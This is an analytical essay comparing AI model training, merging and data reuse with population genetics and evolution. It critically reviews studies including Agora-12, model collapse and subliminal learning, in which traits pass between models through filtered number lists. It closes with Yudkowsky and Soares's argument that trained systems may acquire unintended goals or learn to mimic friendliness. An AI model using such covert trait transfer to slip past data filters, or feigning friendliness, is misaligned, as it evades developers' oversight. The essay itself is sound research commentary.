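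A factor can explain a large share of the variance in a model's answers and still have a small effect on them. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compared simulated survey respondents with the people they represented. With the variance in the human answers set to 1, Gemini's answers had a variance of 0.872, of which the persona explained roughly 0.62, or about 71 per cent. GPT-5-mini's answers had a variance of 0.615, of which the persona explained 0.47, or about 76 per cent. The persona therefore explained a larger share of the variance in GPT-5-mini's answers but changed them less.

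### The Agora-12 experiments

Jeong's main evidence for an interaction between weights and instructions comes from Agora-12, a survival game for language models. According to the project's page, *Agora-12*, twelve agents start each run with 100 units of energy and try to last 50 turns. On each turn an agent can trade, speak, rest or move between a market, a plaza and alleys, and droughts, famines and plagues occur at random. The team ran the game 60 times with four models, in English and Korean, for a total of 720 agents and 24,923 decisions. The average survival rate was 72.5 per cent for Claude 3 Haiku, 48.3 per cent for EXAONE 3.5, 45.0 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 36.3 per cent for Mistral 7B.

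Jeong tested these differences with an analysis of variance. The F statistic divides the variation linked to a factor by the variation among runs under the same conditions, and the p-value is the probability of an F at least that large if the factor had no effect. The choice of model had a strong effect (F = 9.20, p = 0.00005). The interaction between model and language was weaker (F = 2.99, p = 0.039), and language alone had no clear effect (p = 0.235). The p-values are consistent with counting each of the 60 runs as one observation. This is correct because agents that trade with one another are not independent, but it means the sample size is 60 rather than 720.

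The environment in this test was the language of the prompts, but the project's own *Research Log* (2026) casts doubt on the comparison between languages. In early runs, all the Korean agents died while 58 per cent of the English ones survived. The team then noticed that the English prompts contained more advice on survival. Unless the team gave both sets of prompts the same advice before the runs it analysed, the test mixes the effect of language with the effect of advice. Any interaction could then be between model and advice rather than model and language.

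Evidence about personas comes from a second round, in which the team swapped the agents' personas while controlling for their starting positions. *Shell-Core Alignment* gives survival rates for two models under a neutral "Citizen" persona and a more directive "Merchant" persona:

| | Citizen | Merchant |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 95% | 15% |
| EXAONE | 55% | 20% |

Changing the persona from Citizen to Merchant lowered Mistral's performance by 80 percentage points and EXAONE's by 35, so the interaction is 45 points. Mistral did much better than EXAONE as a Citizen but slightly worse as a Merchant, so their ranking reversed, as it did with the two plants. If the figures hold up, nobody could rank these models for the task without knowing their instructions, but the figures cover only two models and two personas.

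Starting position also mattered a great deal. *The Agora* reports that 49.5 per cent of agents that began in the market survived, compared with 6.9 per cent of those that began in the plaza, and it describes the persona effect across the study as "confounded with position". In *Model Medicine*, Jeong says starting position explained 49.5 per cent of behavioural variance. These are different quantities, so one of the descriptions is probably a mistake.

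The Persona Sensitivity Index has a more serious problem. Jeong defines it as the difference between a model's best and worst survival rates across personas, which cannot exceed 100 percentage points, but reports 950 for Mistral. A ratio would fit better, since 95 per cent divided by 0.1 per cent is 950. But one survivor among all 720 agents would already be 0.14 per cent, so the 0.1 would have to be a stand-in for zero, and the index would depend heavily on which stand-in was chosen. The values for other models are also inconsistent. The project's page lists 1.66 for Haiku and 6.00 for EXAONE, while the case report *Extreme Persona Sensitivity* (2026) gives about 50 and 150 and names a newer version of Haiku. The four survival rates above are more informative than the index, and 950 is not a sound basis for any conclusion, including a diagnosis of Mistral, without knowing how Jeong calculated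 it.

Even with consistent figures, Agora-12 would be a narrow test, because it used four models, all now several generations old, in an artificial game with a handful of actions. Jeong recognises much of this, calls survival rate "a blunt instrument" for describing a model's character, and reclassifies the data as "case report-level reference material". Jeong insists that the reclassification is not a demotion, and compares the experiments to Mendel's work on peas. As case reports, however, the results can suggest hypotheses but cannot validate the diagnostic tools built on them.

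A follow-up study gives firmer evidence that differences in weights matter. In *MTI*, Jeong (2026) gave ten small models the same minimal instructions and pressed them to abandon a stated opinion. Some never gave way and others always did. Because the instructions did not vary, the study could not measure an interaction between weights and prompts, and Jeong lists an experiment that crosses several models with several prompts as future work. *Stable Personas* hints at what it might find. Under personas that called for extreme behaviour, Llama averaged 16.5 and GPT OSS 17.9, compared with about 22 for both Gemini and GPT 5.1. The crossed experiment would be easy to run, because researchers can test the same weights with every prompt, much as the grower can plant cuttings of A in every soil.

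### Agents as differentiated cells

Many agents can also run on one set of weights at the same time, and Jeong compares these agents to the cells of a body. In Jeong's example, a main agent with lasting memory and persona files started a subagent for one task. The subagent ran on the same weights but could not edit those files, and it ceased to exist when the task was done. Jeong calls this "agent differentiation", after the differentiation of cells in an embryo.

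Mitchell and Cheney describe how proteins in a cell package the DNA so that some stretches are accessible and others closed, and how regulatory molecules determine which genes are active and how strongly. A prompt does not close off any weights. A standard network uses every layer's weights for every token, whatever role the agent has. Some newer designs, called mixtures of experts, use only some of the weights for each token, but the selection can change from one token to the next.

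Roles have measurable counterparts inside the network. *The Assistant Axis* recorded the average internal activity of three models in several hundred roles, and between 4 and 19 dimensions captured 70 per cent of the variation among the roles. So the comparison with cells holds in that one set of weights can support many distinct ways of working. It also holds for shared faults, because a flaw in the weights is present in every agent that runs on them, just as an inherited mutation is present in nearly every cell.

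Comparing an agent's role to a cell's type is misleading about permanence. When a liver cell divides, it normally produces more liver cells without new instructions, whereas an agent keeps its role only while the text that sets the role remains in its input. *Stable Personas* found that only about 7 per cent of the variance came from differences between conversations under identical conditions, but those conditions included the persona, and behaviour was less stable when the models had none.

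Jeong also suggests that a subagent's work may suffer because it cannot build on its own past. That is possible, but the limit comes from how the developer has arranged access to files. A developer can make a subagent identical to the main agent by giving it the same memory, instructions and permissions, whereas no one can give a liver cell a nerve cell's history and have it do the nerve cell's work.

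## Inheritance, mixing and decline in families of models

Developers make new models from existing ones by fine-tuning a model, averaging the weights of several, or training a new model on text that an older one wrote. In this sense, models have parents and offspring. Population genetics calculates how inherited variants spread or disappear over generations. Researchers can check its equations against measurements of AI systems, which is a stricter test of the analogy than whether the same terms can describe both.

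### Family trees of models

Hugging Face is a website where developers share models, and the entry for a fine-tuned model often names the model it came from. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used these records to draw family trees within a collection of 1.86 million models. One tree begins with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models over five generations. Only two of Granite's 18 children have children of their own. The deepest lineages in the collection run to nearly 40 generations.

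Each entry also includes metadata, a short structured text that lists the model's licence, task, languages and other tags. Laufer and colleagues treated this text as the model's DNA. They counted its terms, gave rare terms more weight and calculated how similar the weighted counts were for pairs of models. Members of one family were much more alike than models picked at random. But siblings, meaning models fine-tuned from the same parent, were more alike than parent and child.

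Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern. Siblings would differ more than parent and child, because two sets of mutations separate siblings and only one separates a child from its parent. Suppose that each child changes its licence with probability μ, independently of its siblings. A parent and child then have the same licence with probability 1 − μ. Two siblings have the same licence if neither changed it, which has probability (1 − μ)², or if both changed to the same new one. Laufer and colleagues found a change of licence in 15 per cent of 320,065 inheritances. With μ = 0.15, parent and child match in 85 per cent of cases, but both siblings keep the parent's licence in only 0.85² ≈ 72 per cent. Coincidental matches add almost nothing to this when there are many licences to choose from.

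Laufer and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes that are frequent and tend to go in the same direction. Models tend to move from restrictive licences to permissive ones, from many languages to English alone, and from long documentation to short. The task changed in 23 per cent of inheritances, and 95 per cent of those changes followed a single ordering of tasks. Similarly, 84 per cent of licence changes followed a single ordering of licences.

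Changes in a consistent direction are not enough to explain why siblings resemble each other more than they resemble their parent. Even if every change led to the same new value, siblings would match with probability (1 − μ)² + μ², which exceeds 1 − μ, the probability that a child matches its parent, only when μ is above one half. Licences and tasks change far less often than that. So either other parts of the metadata change in most inheritances, or the children of a given parent tend to change together. The tag that names a fine-tuned model's parent may contribute to the pattern, because siblings share it and the parent lacks it. It would make siblings look more alike unless Laufer and colleagues removed it first. They found the same pattern in the longer descriptions called model cards, but about 30 per cent of derived models have cards with wording that suggests a program generated them,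 and shared templates would also make siblings look more alike.

The larger difference from biology is that people make these changes deliberately. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include the same agreement, yet many developers relabel such models with the permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT licences. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action. Developers can change a model's licence tag without changing its weights, or vice versa, so the study is good evidence of how they describe their models but can't show how fast or in what direction the models themselves change.

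*LLM DNA* compares the models more directly, using lists of numbers that summarise their behaviour. The researchers gave each model 600 prompts, used another model to convert the answers into numbers that reflect their meaning, and compressed the result into a list. A classifier using these lists distinguished 83 documented pairs of related models from 83 random pairs with about 92 per cent accuracy, and did slightly better when the prompts were strings of random words. The lists also suggested details of descent that were missing from the documentation. For example, the developers of Vicuna 7B said they had fine-tuned it from Llama but did not name the version, and its list placed it among the Llama base models.

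The researchers built a family tree with neighbour-joining, a method that biologists apply to genetic distances. The tree recovered the broad order in which designs and model families appeared, without using release dates. The researchers also concluded from its longer branches that Qwen and Gemma evolve faster than Llama, which is doubtful because their own test shows that distance does not build up steadily. Fine-tuning Llama 3 on ten mathematics examples moved its list by 0.69, and 10,000 examples moved it by only 0.80. A branch may therefore be long because of one small round of training. Developers usually train a new generation's base model from fresh random weights, so a link between Llama 2 and Llama 3 probably reflects similar data and methods rather than inherited weights.

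### Retraining as genetic drift

A model can also inherit from another through data alone. If developers train each generation on the previous one's output, rare knowledge tends to vanish and quality may decline. Researchers call this model collapse. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, the Imperial College London biologist Gilestro (2026) analyses it as genetic drift, the random loss of variants in a finite population.

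Suppose a model gives a certain fact in 1 per cent of its answers, and its successor learns from 100 of the first model's answers. The chance that none of them contains the fact is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 per cent. If that happens, the successor never learns the fact, and neither do later models in the line, even though nothing selected against it. On average, the fact's frequency stays the same from one generation to the next, but chance moves it up and down, and once it reaches zero it stays there.

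Biologists describe this with the Wright–Fisher model, in which every generation is a random sample of n draws from the last. Gilestro represents a model's knowledge as a set of items with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and measures diversity as the probability that two randomly chosen items differ:

H = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

Two items picked from the new sample are the same draw with probability 1/n, in which case they can't differ. Otherwise they are separate draws from the parent and differ as often as before. Each generation therefore keeps a fraction 1 − 1/n of the diversity, and after t generations the expected value is

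H_t = H₀ (1 − 1/n)ᵗ

For example, four equally common items give a starting diversity of H₀ = 1 − 4 × (1/4)² = 0.75. With 100 samples per generation, diversity falls to 0.75 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.27 after 100 generations. With 1,000 samples per generation, it falls only to 0.68.

Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, independently proves that the simplest form of text reuse, in which a model learns only how common each word is, follows the same equations. Riis adds that if people or programs filter the text for quality or correctness before reuse, this can preserve complex structure that unfiltered reuse would lose. Riis does not claim that real language models work like the simple ones in the proof.

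Gilestro's simulation matches the formulas to within 0.5 per cent, but this mainly checks the programming, since the simulation consists of Wright–Fisher sampling. Trained networks provide a more informative test, and they departed from the formula in opposite directions. Networks that generated sequences spread some probability onto items they had never seen, so they collapsed more slowly. An image generator concentrated on its most common outputs and collapsed faster. After fifteen generations of training on its predecessors' handwritten digits, it had gone from thirty kinds of digit to a single blurred shape. Gilestro reproduced both departures by adding one adjustable number to the model. Drift is thus a useful baseline, but predicting how fast a particular network will decline also requires measuring that network's bias.

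### How much real data prevents collapse

In biology, immigrants can replace variants that a small population has lost. Gilestro gives the same role to real data. If a new model learns from n samples of its parent's output and m samples of real data, diversity settles at

H = H* × m(2n + m − 1) / (n + 2nm + m²)

where H* is the diversity of the real data. When m is much smaller than n, this is close to H* × 2m/(2m + 1), and n has dropped out. One real sample per generation keeps 2/3 of the diversity, and ten keep 20/21, or about 95 per cent. With 200 inherited samples, ten real ones make up nearly 5 per cent of the training set. With two million they make up 0.0005 per cent, and the result is the same.

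The reason is that a larger inherited sample weakens drift and the influence of real data by the same factor, so the two effects cancel. Drift removes about 1/n of the diversity in each generation, and real data make up about m/n of the training set. Conservation biologists have a similar rule of thumb that one migrant per generation is enough to keep a small population connected to a larger one.

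This measure of diversity depends mostly on common items, so a model can keep 95 per cent of it and still lose rare knowledge. An item with frequency p has a probability of about 1 − e⁻ᵐᵖ of appearing at least once among m real samples. If each generation includes 10,000 real samples, an item that occurs once in 10,000 real examples has only a 63 per cent chance of appearing in any given generation. The real data also has to cover the right subject. When Gilestro divided the simulated knowledge into ten topics, real data aimed at one topic saved about half of its rare items, while the same amount spread across all ten saved 7 per cent.

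Real data also reduced collapse in every trained network. The image generator kept all thirty kinds of digit with about 10 per cent real data, roughly twice what the simulation needed. Gilestro reports these tests by the share of real data, so they confirm that real data help but not that the count matters rather than the share. Gilestro does cite a study by Joshua Kazdan and colleagues in which the number of real samples predicted collapse better than their proportion. But *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes a proof that stability depends on a high enough proportion of real data, and Gilestro mentions an optimal share of about 60 per cent for a kind of statistical regression. Gilestro attributes that figure to regression weighing errors on every example equally, whereas the drift model tracks which items survive. The count rule is therefore well supported for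 the survival of items in a simple model, but it is not yet a reliable guide to training a language model.

The Wright–Fisher model also assumes that each generation replaces the one before. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that many studies of collapse unrealistically make the same assumption by deleting all earlier data in each round. Developers usually keep old data and add to it. According to *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026), earlier work found that accumulating data avoids collapse, but training each generation on a fixed-size sample from the growing pool still causes slow degradation.

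Schaeffer and colleagues also found eight definitions of model collapse in the literature. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while others said it wasn't collapse because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues think catastrophic collapse is easy to avoid but the loss of rare data is a real threat. That is also the loss the drift model explains best.

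### Merging as sexual reproduction

If one line of models has lost an item, another may still have it, so combining the two lines might restore it. Gilestro compares model merging to sex, through which organisms combine their genes.

Averaging models can bring back blending inheritance, the idea that offspring are an average of their parents, which biologists have abandoned. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin objected to Darwin that, under blending, the effect of a rare useful variant would halve at every cross and soon disappear. Mendel's work later answered the objection by showing that parents pass on genes intact.

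Suppose one of four parent models produces a certain item in 0.1 per cent of its samples and the others never produce it. If a child model learns from 100 samples of one randomly chosen parent, the chance that the item appears among them is ¼ × (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) ≈ 2.4 per cent. If it learns from 100 samples of the four parents' averaged output, the item's frequency is 0.025 per cent, and the chance is 1 − 0.99975¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.5 per cent. Averaging the four parents barely raises the chance, because it ensures that the parent with the item is included but makes the item four times as rare in the output.

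Most merging averages the models' weights instead of their outputs, and the effect on behaviour is less predictable because a network's output is not a simple sum of its weights. But if a particular change is present in the weights of only one of N parents, averaging shrinks it to 1/N of its size. Averaging may have worked well for Olmo 3 because its two copies had trained on the same kinds of material, so neither had a skill that the other lacked.

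Gilestro trained three adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to an unchanged base model, and then merged them. One adapter specialised in list puzzles, one in string puzzles and one in arithmetic. With a base model of 0.5 billion weights, the merged model scored 0.65 across all three families of task, and the best specialist scored 0.59. With a base of 7 billion weights, the merged model scored 0.87 and the best specialist 0.81. Biologists would call this a Fisher–Muller effect, after Ronald Fisher and Hermann Muller, who argued that sex speeds up adaptation by combining useful variants that arose in different individuals.

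The advantage depended on task difficulty and the merging method. On the smaller base model, a method that discards conflicting changes clearly beat the best specialist, while the plain average's lead could have been due to chance. On harder tasks with the larger base model, the average only equalled the best specialist, at 0.41, while keeping the specialists separate and sending each question to the right one scored 0.50. Sexual reproduction has no equivalent, since a child can't consult intact copies of its parents' genomes and use whichever suits the problem.

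### Where the predictions from genetics failed

Gilestro's longest experiment followed three lineages of language models for six generations. All started from the same base model of 1.5 billion weights, and each learned one new skill per generation, in a different order, while also training on examples of its earlier skills. Some lineages never merged, some had to merge with another lineage in every generation, and some could keep the unchanged parent if the merged model scored no better.

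| Policy | Final accuracy over six skills |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.80 |
| Merge only if it helps | 0.79 |
| Merge with an ancestor from three generations earlier | 0.66 |
| Merge with another lineage every generation | 0.27 |

Forced merging with another lineage kept pace for three generations, and then accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.27. Optional merging led at first, 0.68 to 0.60, but the lead disappeared and it finished no better than never merging. Merging with an ancestor did far better than forced merging with another lineage but still finished well below never merging, although Gilestro describes it as a way to avoid the collapse entirely.

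A prediction about the rate of merging also failed. Some genes affect how often other genes recombine, and the theory of such genes implies that recombination should become rarer when it stops producing useful new combinations. By analogy, lineages should refuse merges once their partners have no new skills. In the first test, refusals rose from 44 to 100 per cent as the partners' skills converged, as predicted. Gilestro then changed the order of the skills so that partners had no new skills at the start, the most in the third generation and none again at the end. Refusals rose in much the same way, from 44 to 89 per cent. Once Gilestro controlled for the generation, the correlation between refusals and the partner's new skills was close to zero (−0.07). Merging for the early generations and then stopping worked equally well.

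The cause of the collapse remains unclear. Gilestro suspected conflicting conventions, since some lineages had learned to answer a two-way question with "yes" or "no" and others with "1" or "2". But teaching the conflicting skills earlier or later did not make the collapse start correspondingly earlier or later, and in one version it began before the conflict was introduced. The adapters' age and the number of skills they held both increased with each generation, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

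Conflicting conventions do damage individual merges. In small image classifiers, increasing the share of contradictory labels reduced the merged network's accuracy from 0.97 to 0.03. Training two networks separately on different classes, for up to 6.4 times as long as their original training, did not cause this damage. Each network scored about 0.50 alone, and averaging the two produced a network that scored 0.955. In the usual account of how species form, separated populations gradually accumulate genetic changes that are harmless in each but harmful in combination. Gilestro looked for this kind of incompatibility in the networks and did not find it.

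Developers can get some indication of how much damage a merge will do by asking both parent models the same questions beforehand and counting their disagreements. Across 39 pairs of language-model specialists, this count had a correlation of 0.45 with the damage from merging. The similarity of the parents' weight changes was a less reliable guide. Its correlation with the damage fell from 0.60 to 0.03 when Gilestro added pairs that had shared training data without conflict.

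Gilestro's conclusion that population genetics transfers to AI "almost wholesale" is too strong. Drift and blending describe real effects, but several other correspondences are supported only by simulations that already follow the biological equations, and the main test of merging over generations used one base model. Gilestro acknowledges that nobody can yet measure how much two real skills depend on each other, which makes the results of a merge hard to predict. Gilestro's larger open problem is fitness, because the people who run a population of models choose how to score them, whereas an organism either survives or does not. In a simulation that scored agents only on agreement with one another, the population settled confidently on a wrong answer.

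### Inheritance of acquired traits

In Gilestro's lineages, each child started from its parent's trained adapter, so it inherited whatever the parent had learned. The French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck proposed that organisms inherit traits their parents acquired during life, so a blacksmith's children, for instance, might be born with stronger arms. Biologists rejected this as a general account of heredity because parents do not generally pass on acquired traits, such as the ability to play the violin. Lamarck's idea does describe models, since developers copy the weights that training has changed.

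A model can lose a skill it inherited, because further training can overwrite the same weights. In lineages where merging was optional, accuracy on the first skill rose from 0.85 to 0.88 over the generations, but every child had also practised 150 examples of its lineage's old skills. Lineages that had to merge scored 0.24 on the skills they had learned. Faults are inherited in the same way as skills, so a developer who fine-tunes a flawed model should assume the flaw remains until a test shows otherwise.

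### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Acquired traits can also pass between models when no one copies any weights. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 under the name subliminal learning, and published a later version in *Nature* in 2026. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the basic experiment:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and ask it to continue lists of numbers.
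2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers.
3. They fine-tune a "student", which starts from the same base model, on the remaining lists without showing it the instruction about owls.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it often names the owl.

The usual explanation starts from the weights. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a short derivation. Let θ₀ be the original weights, and suppose that the teacher's preference comes from shifting them by a small vector d, so that its weights are θ₀ + d. The student also starts at θ₀, and training on the teacher's numbers shifts it by a vector s. Its squared distance from the teacher changes by

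‖s − d‖² − ‖d‖² = ‖s‖² − 2 s·d

If s points partly in the same direction as d, then s·d is positive, and a small enough step brings the student closer to the teacher. Cloud and colleagues proved that, under suitable conditions, training on the teacher's output pushes a student with the same starting weights in such a direction. The shift that helps the student reproduce the numbers then also gives it some of the teacher's preference for owls. In a network with different weights, the same shift could have a different effect. The derivation fits a teacher with altered weights better than one that has only been instructed to prefer owls, because an instruction changes the network's activity but not its weights.

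Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how closely related the teacher and student models have to be for subliminal learning to occur. They used small Pythia models that differed in their random starting weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. The table shows how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did, and how much the animal's probability rose in those students.

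| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same random start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different random start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The student and teacher therefore don't need to start from the same pretrained model, but the effect is far stronger when they do. Same-model pairs had no consistent advantage, however, when the student learned from the teacher's full list of probabilities for each next word instead of from sampled numbers.

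Skills can pass in this way too. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher that had learned to count the letters in words and then answered unrelated instructions. Training on those answers made a student with the same base model 16.8 percentage points better at counting letters in one set-up and 32.5 points better in another. A control student trained on the unmodified model's answers did not improve. Neither did a student from a different model family, Nemotron, which scored 9.5 per cent. Direct training on the task raised Nemotron's score to 80.9 per cent, so it was able to learn to count letters.

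More distant relatives may fall in between. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) compares the conversational and reasoning versions of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3. For each of ten traits, the researchers extracted the change in internal activity that accompanied the trait in one version. This change helped predict the other version's output when that version had the same trait. It helped less with numbers than with ordinary text, and it did not help between unrelated families.

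Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that it depends on LoRA, a method of fine-tuning that trains a small adapter, because it disappeared when they trained all the weights. But Tang and colleagues later obtained the effect while training all the weights of a small model, and Feng and colleagues found that full fine-tuning needs far more data to produce it. With about 25,800 lists from a teacher that favoured cats, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat 3 per cent of the time, while a student with the smallest possible adapter named it 87 per cent of the time. Nief and colleagues also found that the trait can depend on context. One student chose the wolf about 50 per cent of the time under the standing instruction it had trained with, but only about 13 per cent when they removed that instruction.

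Biology has no close counterpart to this. Children learn from unrelated teachers as well as from parents, but they learn from what those teachers say and do, not from lists of numbers that have nothing to do with the lesson. AI developers who remove every mention of a trait from a model's output may not stop the trait from reaching the next model. They also need to know whether the two models are related, and the family trees that *LLM DNA* reconstructs can help them find out.

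## Training as evolution

Population genetics describes what happens to a family of models over many rounds of training. Writers on AI safety more often compare evolution to a single training run, in which gradient descent adjusts the weights of one network. Evolution and gradient descent share much of their mathematics. Some writers argue that they also share a tendency to produce minds with unintended goals, but the shared mathematics doesn't settle whether they do.

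### One step of each process

Gradient descent changes each weight w by

Δw = −η · ∂L/∂w

where η is the learning rate and L is the loss. Since L = −ln p, with p the probability that the model gave to the correct token, the same rule can be written as

Δw = η · ∂(ln p)/∂w

A toy model with one weight, w, gives the correct token probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). At w = 0, p is 0.5 and the loss, −ln p, is 0.693. The slope of ln p is 1 − p = 0.5, so with a learning rate of 0.2, one training step raises w by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The probability rises to 0.525 and the loss falls to 0.644.

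In the 1970s the biologist Russell Lande derived a similar equation for a population:

Δz̄ = G · ∂(ln W̄)/∂z̄

Here z̄ is the average value of a trait, and Δz̄ is its change over one generation. G is the genetic variance, the part of the trait's variance that parents pass on to their offspring. W̄ is mean fitness, the average number of surviving offspring, and the last factor is how much ln W̄ would rise for each unit increase in z̄. Suppose some finches have an average beak depth of 10 mm and a genetic variance of 0.5 mm², and ln W̄ rises by 0.2 for each extra millimetre. The average then increases by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 mm, to 10.1 mm.

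*Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) calls Lande's equation "literally gradient ascent". In that equation, genetic variance takes the place of the learning rate, and fitness takes the place of the probability.

With several traits, G becomes a matrix that also contains the covariances between them. Suppose beak depth and beak length have a genetic covariance of 0.3 mm², and selection acts only on depth. Beaks still become 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 mm longer, because some of the genes that deepen them also lengthen them. In plain gradient descent, by contrast, a weight does not change if its own slope is zero.

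### From the Price equation to optimisers

Lande's equation follows from a more general one, which George Price published in 1970. Let r be an individual's relative fitness, meaning its number of offspring divided by the population average. Let z be its trait, and Δz the difference between its offspring's trait and its own. Then

Δz̄ = Cov(r, z) + E(r Δz)

The covariance is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second term is the average change in the trait from parent to offspring, weighted by how many offspring each parent has.

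Suppose half the plants in a field are 20 cm tall with a relative fitness of 0.8, and half are 30 cm tall with a relative fitness of 1.2. If offspring were exactly as tall as their parents, the average would rise from 25 cm to 0.5 × 0.8 × 20 + 0.5 × 1.2 × 30 = 26 cm, so the covariance is 1 cm. If every offspring is instead 0.5 cm shorter than its parent, the second term is −0.5 cm and the average rises to 25.5 cm. The equation holds for any population because it only divides a change in an average into two parts.

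Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses it to connect selection with machine learning. The covariance equals the variance of the trait times the slope of the line that best fits relative fitness against the trait. In the field of plants, the variance is 25 cm² and the slope is 0.04 per cm, which again gives 1 cm. If the population clusters closely around its average, the slope becomes an ordinary gradient, as in Lande's equation. Frank then writes a general law for both fields:

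Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here θ is a list of traits or weights, and the force f is usually the gradient of performance. The metric M is a matrix that rescales the step in each direction. The bias b covers changes that do not come from the current gradient, and ξ is random noise that averages to zero.

| Process | Metric | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Variances and covariances of the traits | Changes between parent and offspring |
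| Gradient descent | The learning rate, equal in all directions | None |
| Newton's method | Inverse of the curvature, so steps are short where the slope changes quickly | None |
| Adam, a widely used optimiser | A separate scale for each weight, estimated from past gradients | Momentum, which carries over part of earlier steps |

The law is so general that it rules out very little. Frank describes it as "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts". Grimmer objects that people can use it to label the parts of an optimiser without identifying an evolutionary process that would produce it, and that Frank adds the noise term without deriving it from biology.

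Grimmer instead starts with a large asexual population, whose members pass on their genotypes with random mutations of variance μ², and follows a small cluster of similar individuals with variance σ². In each generation, the cluster's average genotype moves by σ² times the gradient of log fitness, and the cluster's variance grows by μ². The descendants of a single individual make no progress in the first generation because selection has no variation to act on. Their average moves by μ² times the gradient in the second generation and 2μ² times the gradient in the third.

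These formulas hold only while the cluster stays small, so Grimmer repeatedly picks a random smaller cluster within it. Each pick shifts the average by a random amount, with variance

μ² − (σ²_new − σ²_old)

If μ² is 0.001 and the cluster's variance, σ², falls from 0.010 to 0.008, the variance of the noise is 0.003. This noise is genetic drift. Since the noise's variance can't be negative, σ² can't grow by more than μ² in a generation.

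Stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a sample of the data, simulates evolution once it includes this noise. Several approximations of Newton's method do too, with small adjustments. Adam needs a larger change because it adds past gradients directly to the step. Grimmer's version instead uses past gradients to increase the cluster's variance in their direction.

This result is stronger than Frank's, but it doesn't show that existing models evolved, since developers don't normally add the required noise. Even with the noise, a training run simulates one line of descent. Reconstructing the whole population would take many runs, each weighted by the fitness its line had accumulated. The derivation also excludes sexual reproduction and any case in which an individual's fitness depends on its rivals' traits.

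### What the equations leave out

Lande's equation and the gradient descent rule both leave out how the process finds the slope. Gradient descent computes the slope for every weight, whereas mutations are random with respect to fitness. In a network with N weights, a random change typically has about 1/√N of its length in the direction of the gradient. For the 32 billion weights of the larger Olmo 3 model, that is about 1/180,000, and half of all random changes point away from improvement. A population can still climb the slope on average, but only because many individuals carry different mutations and some leave fewer offspring than others.

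Selection also depends on the variation in a population. Strong selection uses up variation in the favoured direction, which slows further change until mutation restores it. By contrast, a developer training a model can choose the learning rate.

Members of a population also affect one another's success. Kaj Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* gives a textbook example in which some fruit bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours. The trees replace the bushes, but then they shade one another, put energy into wood and produce less fruit than the bushes did, so selection has lowered the population's mean fitness. Pretraining has no counterpart to this, because a model's loss on a text doesn't depend on how other models perform.

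The largest difference is what each process changes. Selection alters which genes the next generation inherits, and everything an individual brain has learned dies with it unless culture passes it on. Gradient descent changes the network itself. It also receives far more feedback. A life yields one count of offspring, while each step of Olmo 3's pretraining yielded about 8 million prediction errors, one for every token. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, published on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares estimate that natural selection could learn a handful of bits per generation. They think gradient descent can learn more from a thousand batches of text than selection writes into genes in a thousand generations.

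### From reproductive success to unintended goals

Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless use human evolution as a warning about AI. Yudkowsky had set out the puzzle in an earlier essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*. In principle, an organism could want only to spread its genes and work out everything else from that. It would eat fatty food only as long as this helped it reproduce. Humans enjoy the food for its own sake, and have invented cookies as well as condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

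The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection favoured humans who reproduced successfully.
2. The humans who resulted want other things, such as good food, sex and friendship, and many of them use contraception.
3. Training resembles natural selection in the respect that matters, because it adjusts a system's inner workings to improve its outward behaviour without specifying what the system should want.
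4. Trained systems may therefore want things that their makers did not intend.

One example is enough to show that unintended goals may arise. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a stronger conclusion, that current methods are likely to produce such goals and that they would be disastrous in a system much more intelligent than people. Most of the disagreement is about whether the human example supports this stronger conclusion.

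Yudkowsky and Soares warn against loose biological analogies and don't claim that training and evolution are alike in general. They use the differences to argue against a more hopeful analogy, that AI systems will become kind as humans did. They argue that a small genome can't hold a complete guide to deception, so genes that made people genuine friends were a simple way to make them look like good friends. Gradient descent can store an enormous number of conversational patterns, so a model could learn to talk like a friend without anything resembling friendship. *Human Values Are Contingent*, another page on the book's website, adds that early humans probably predicted one another by using their own brains as a template, which may be why people wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe. A model doesn't start with a human-like brain to use as a template.

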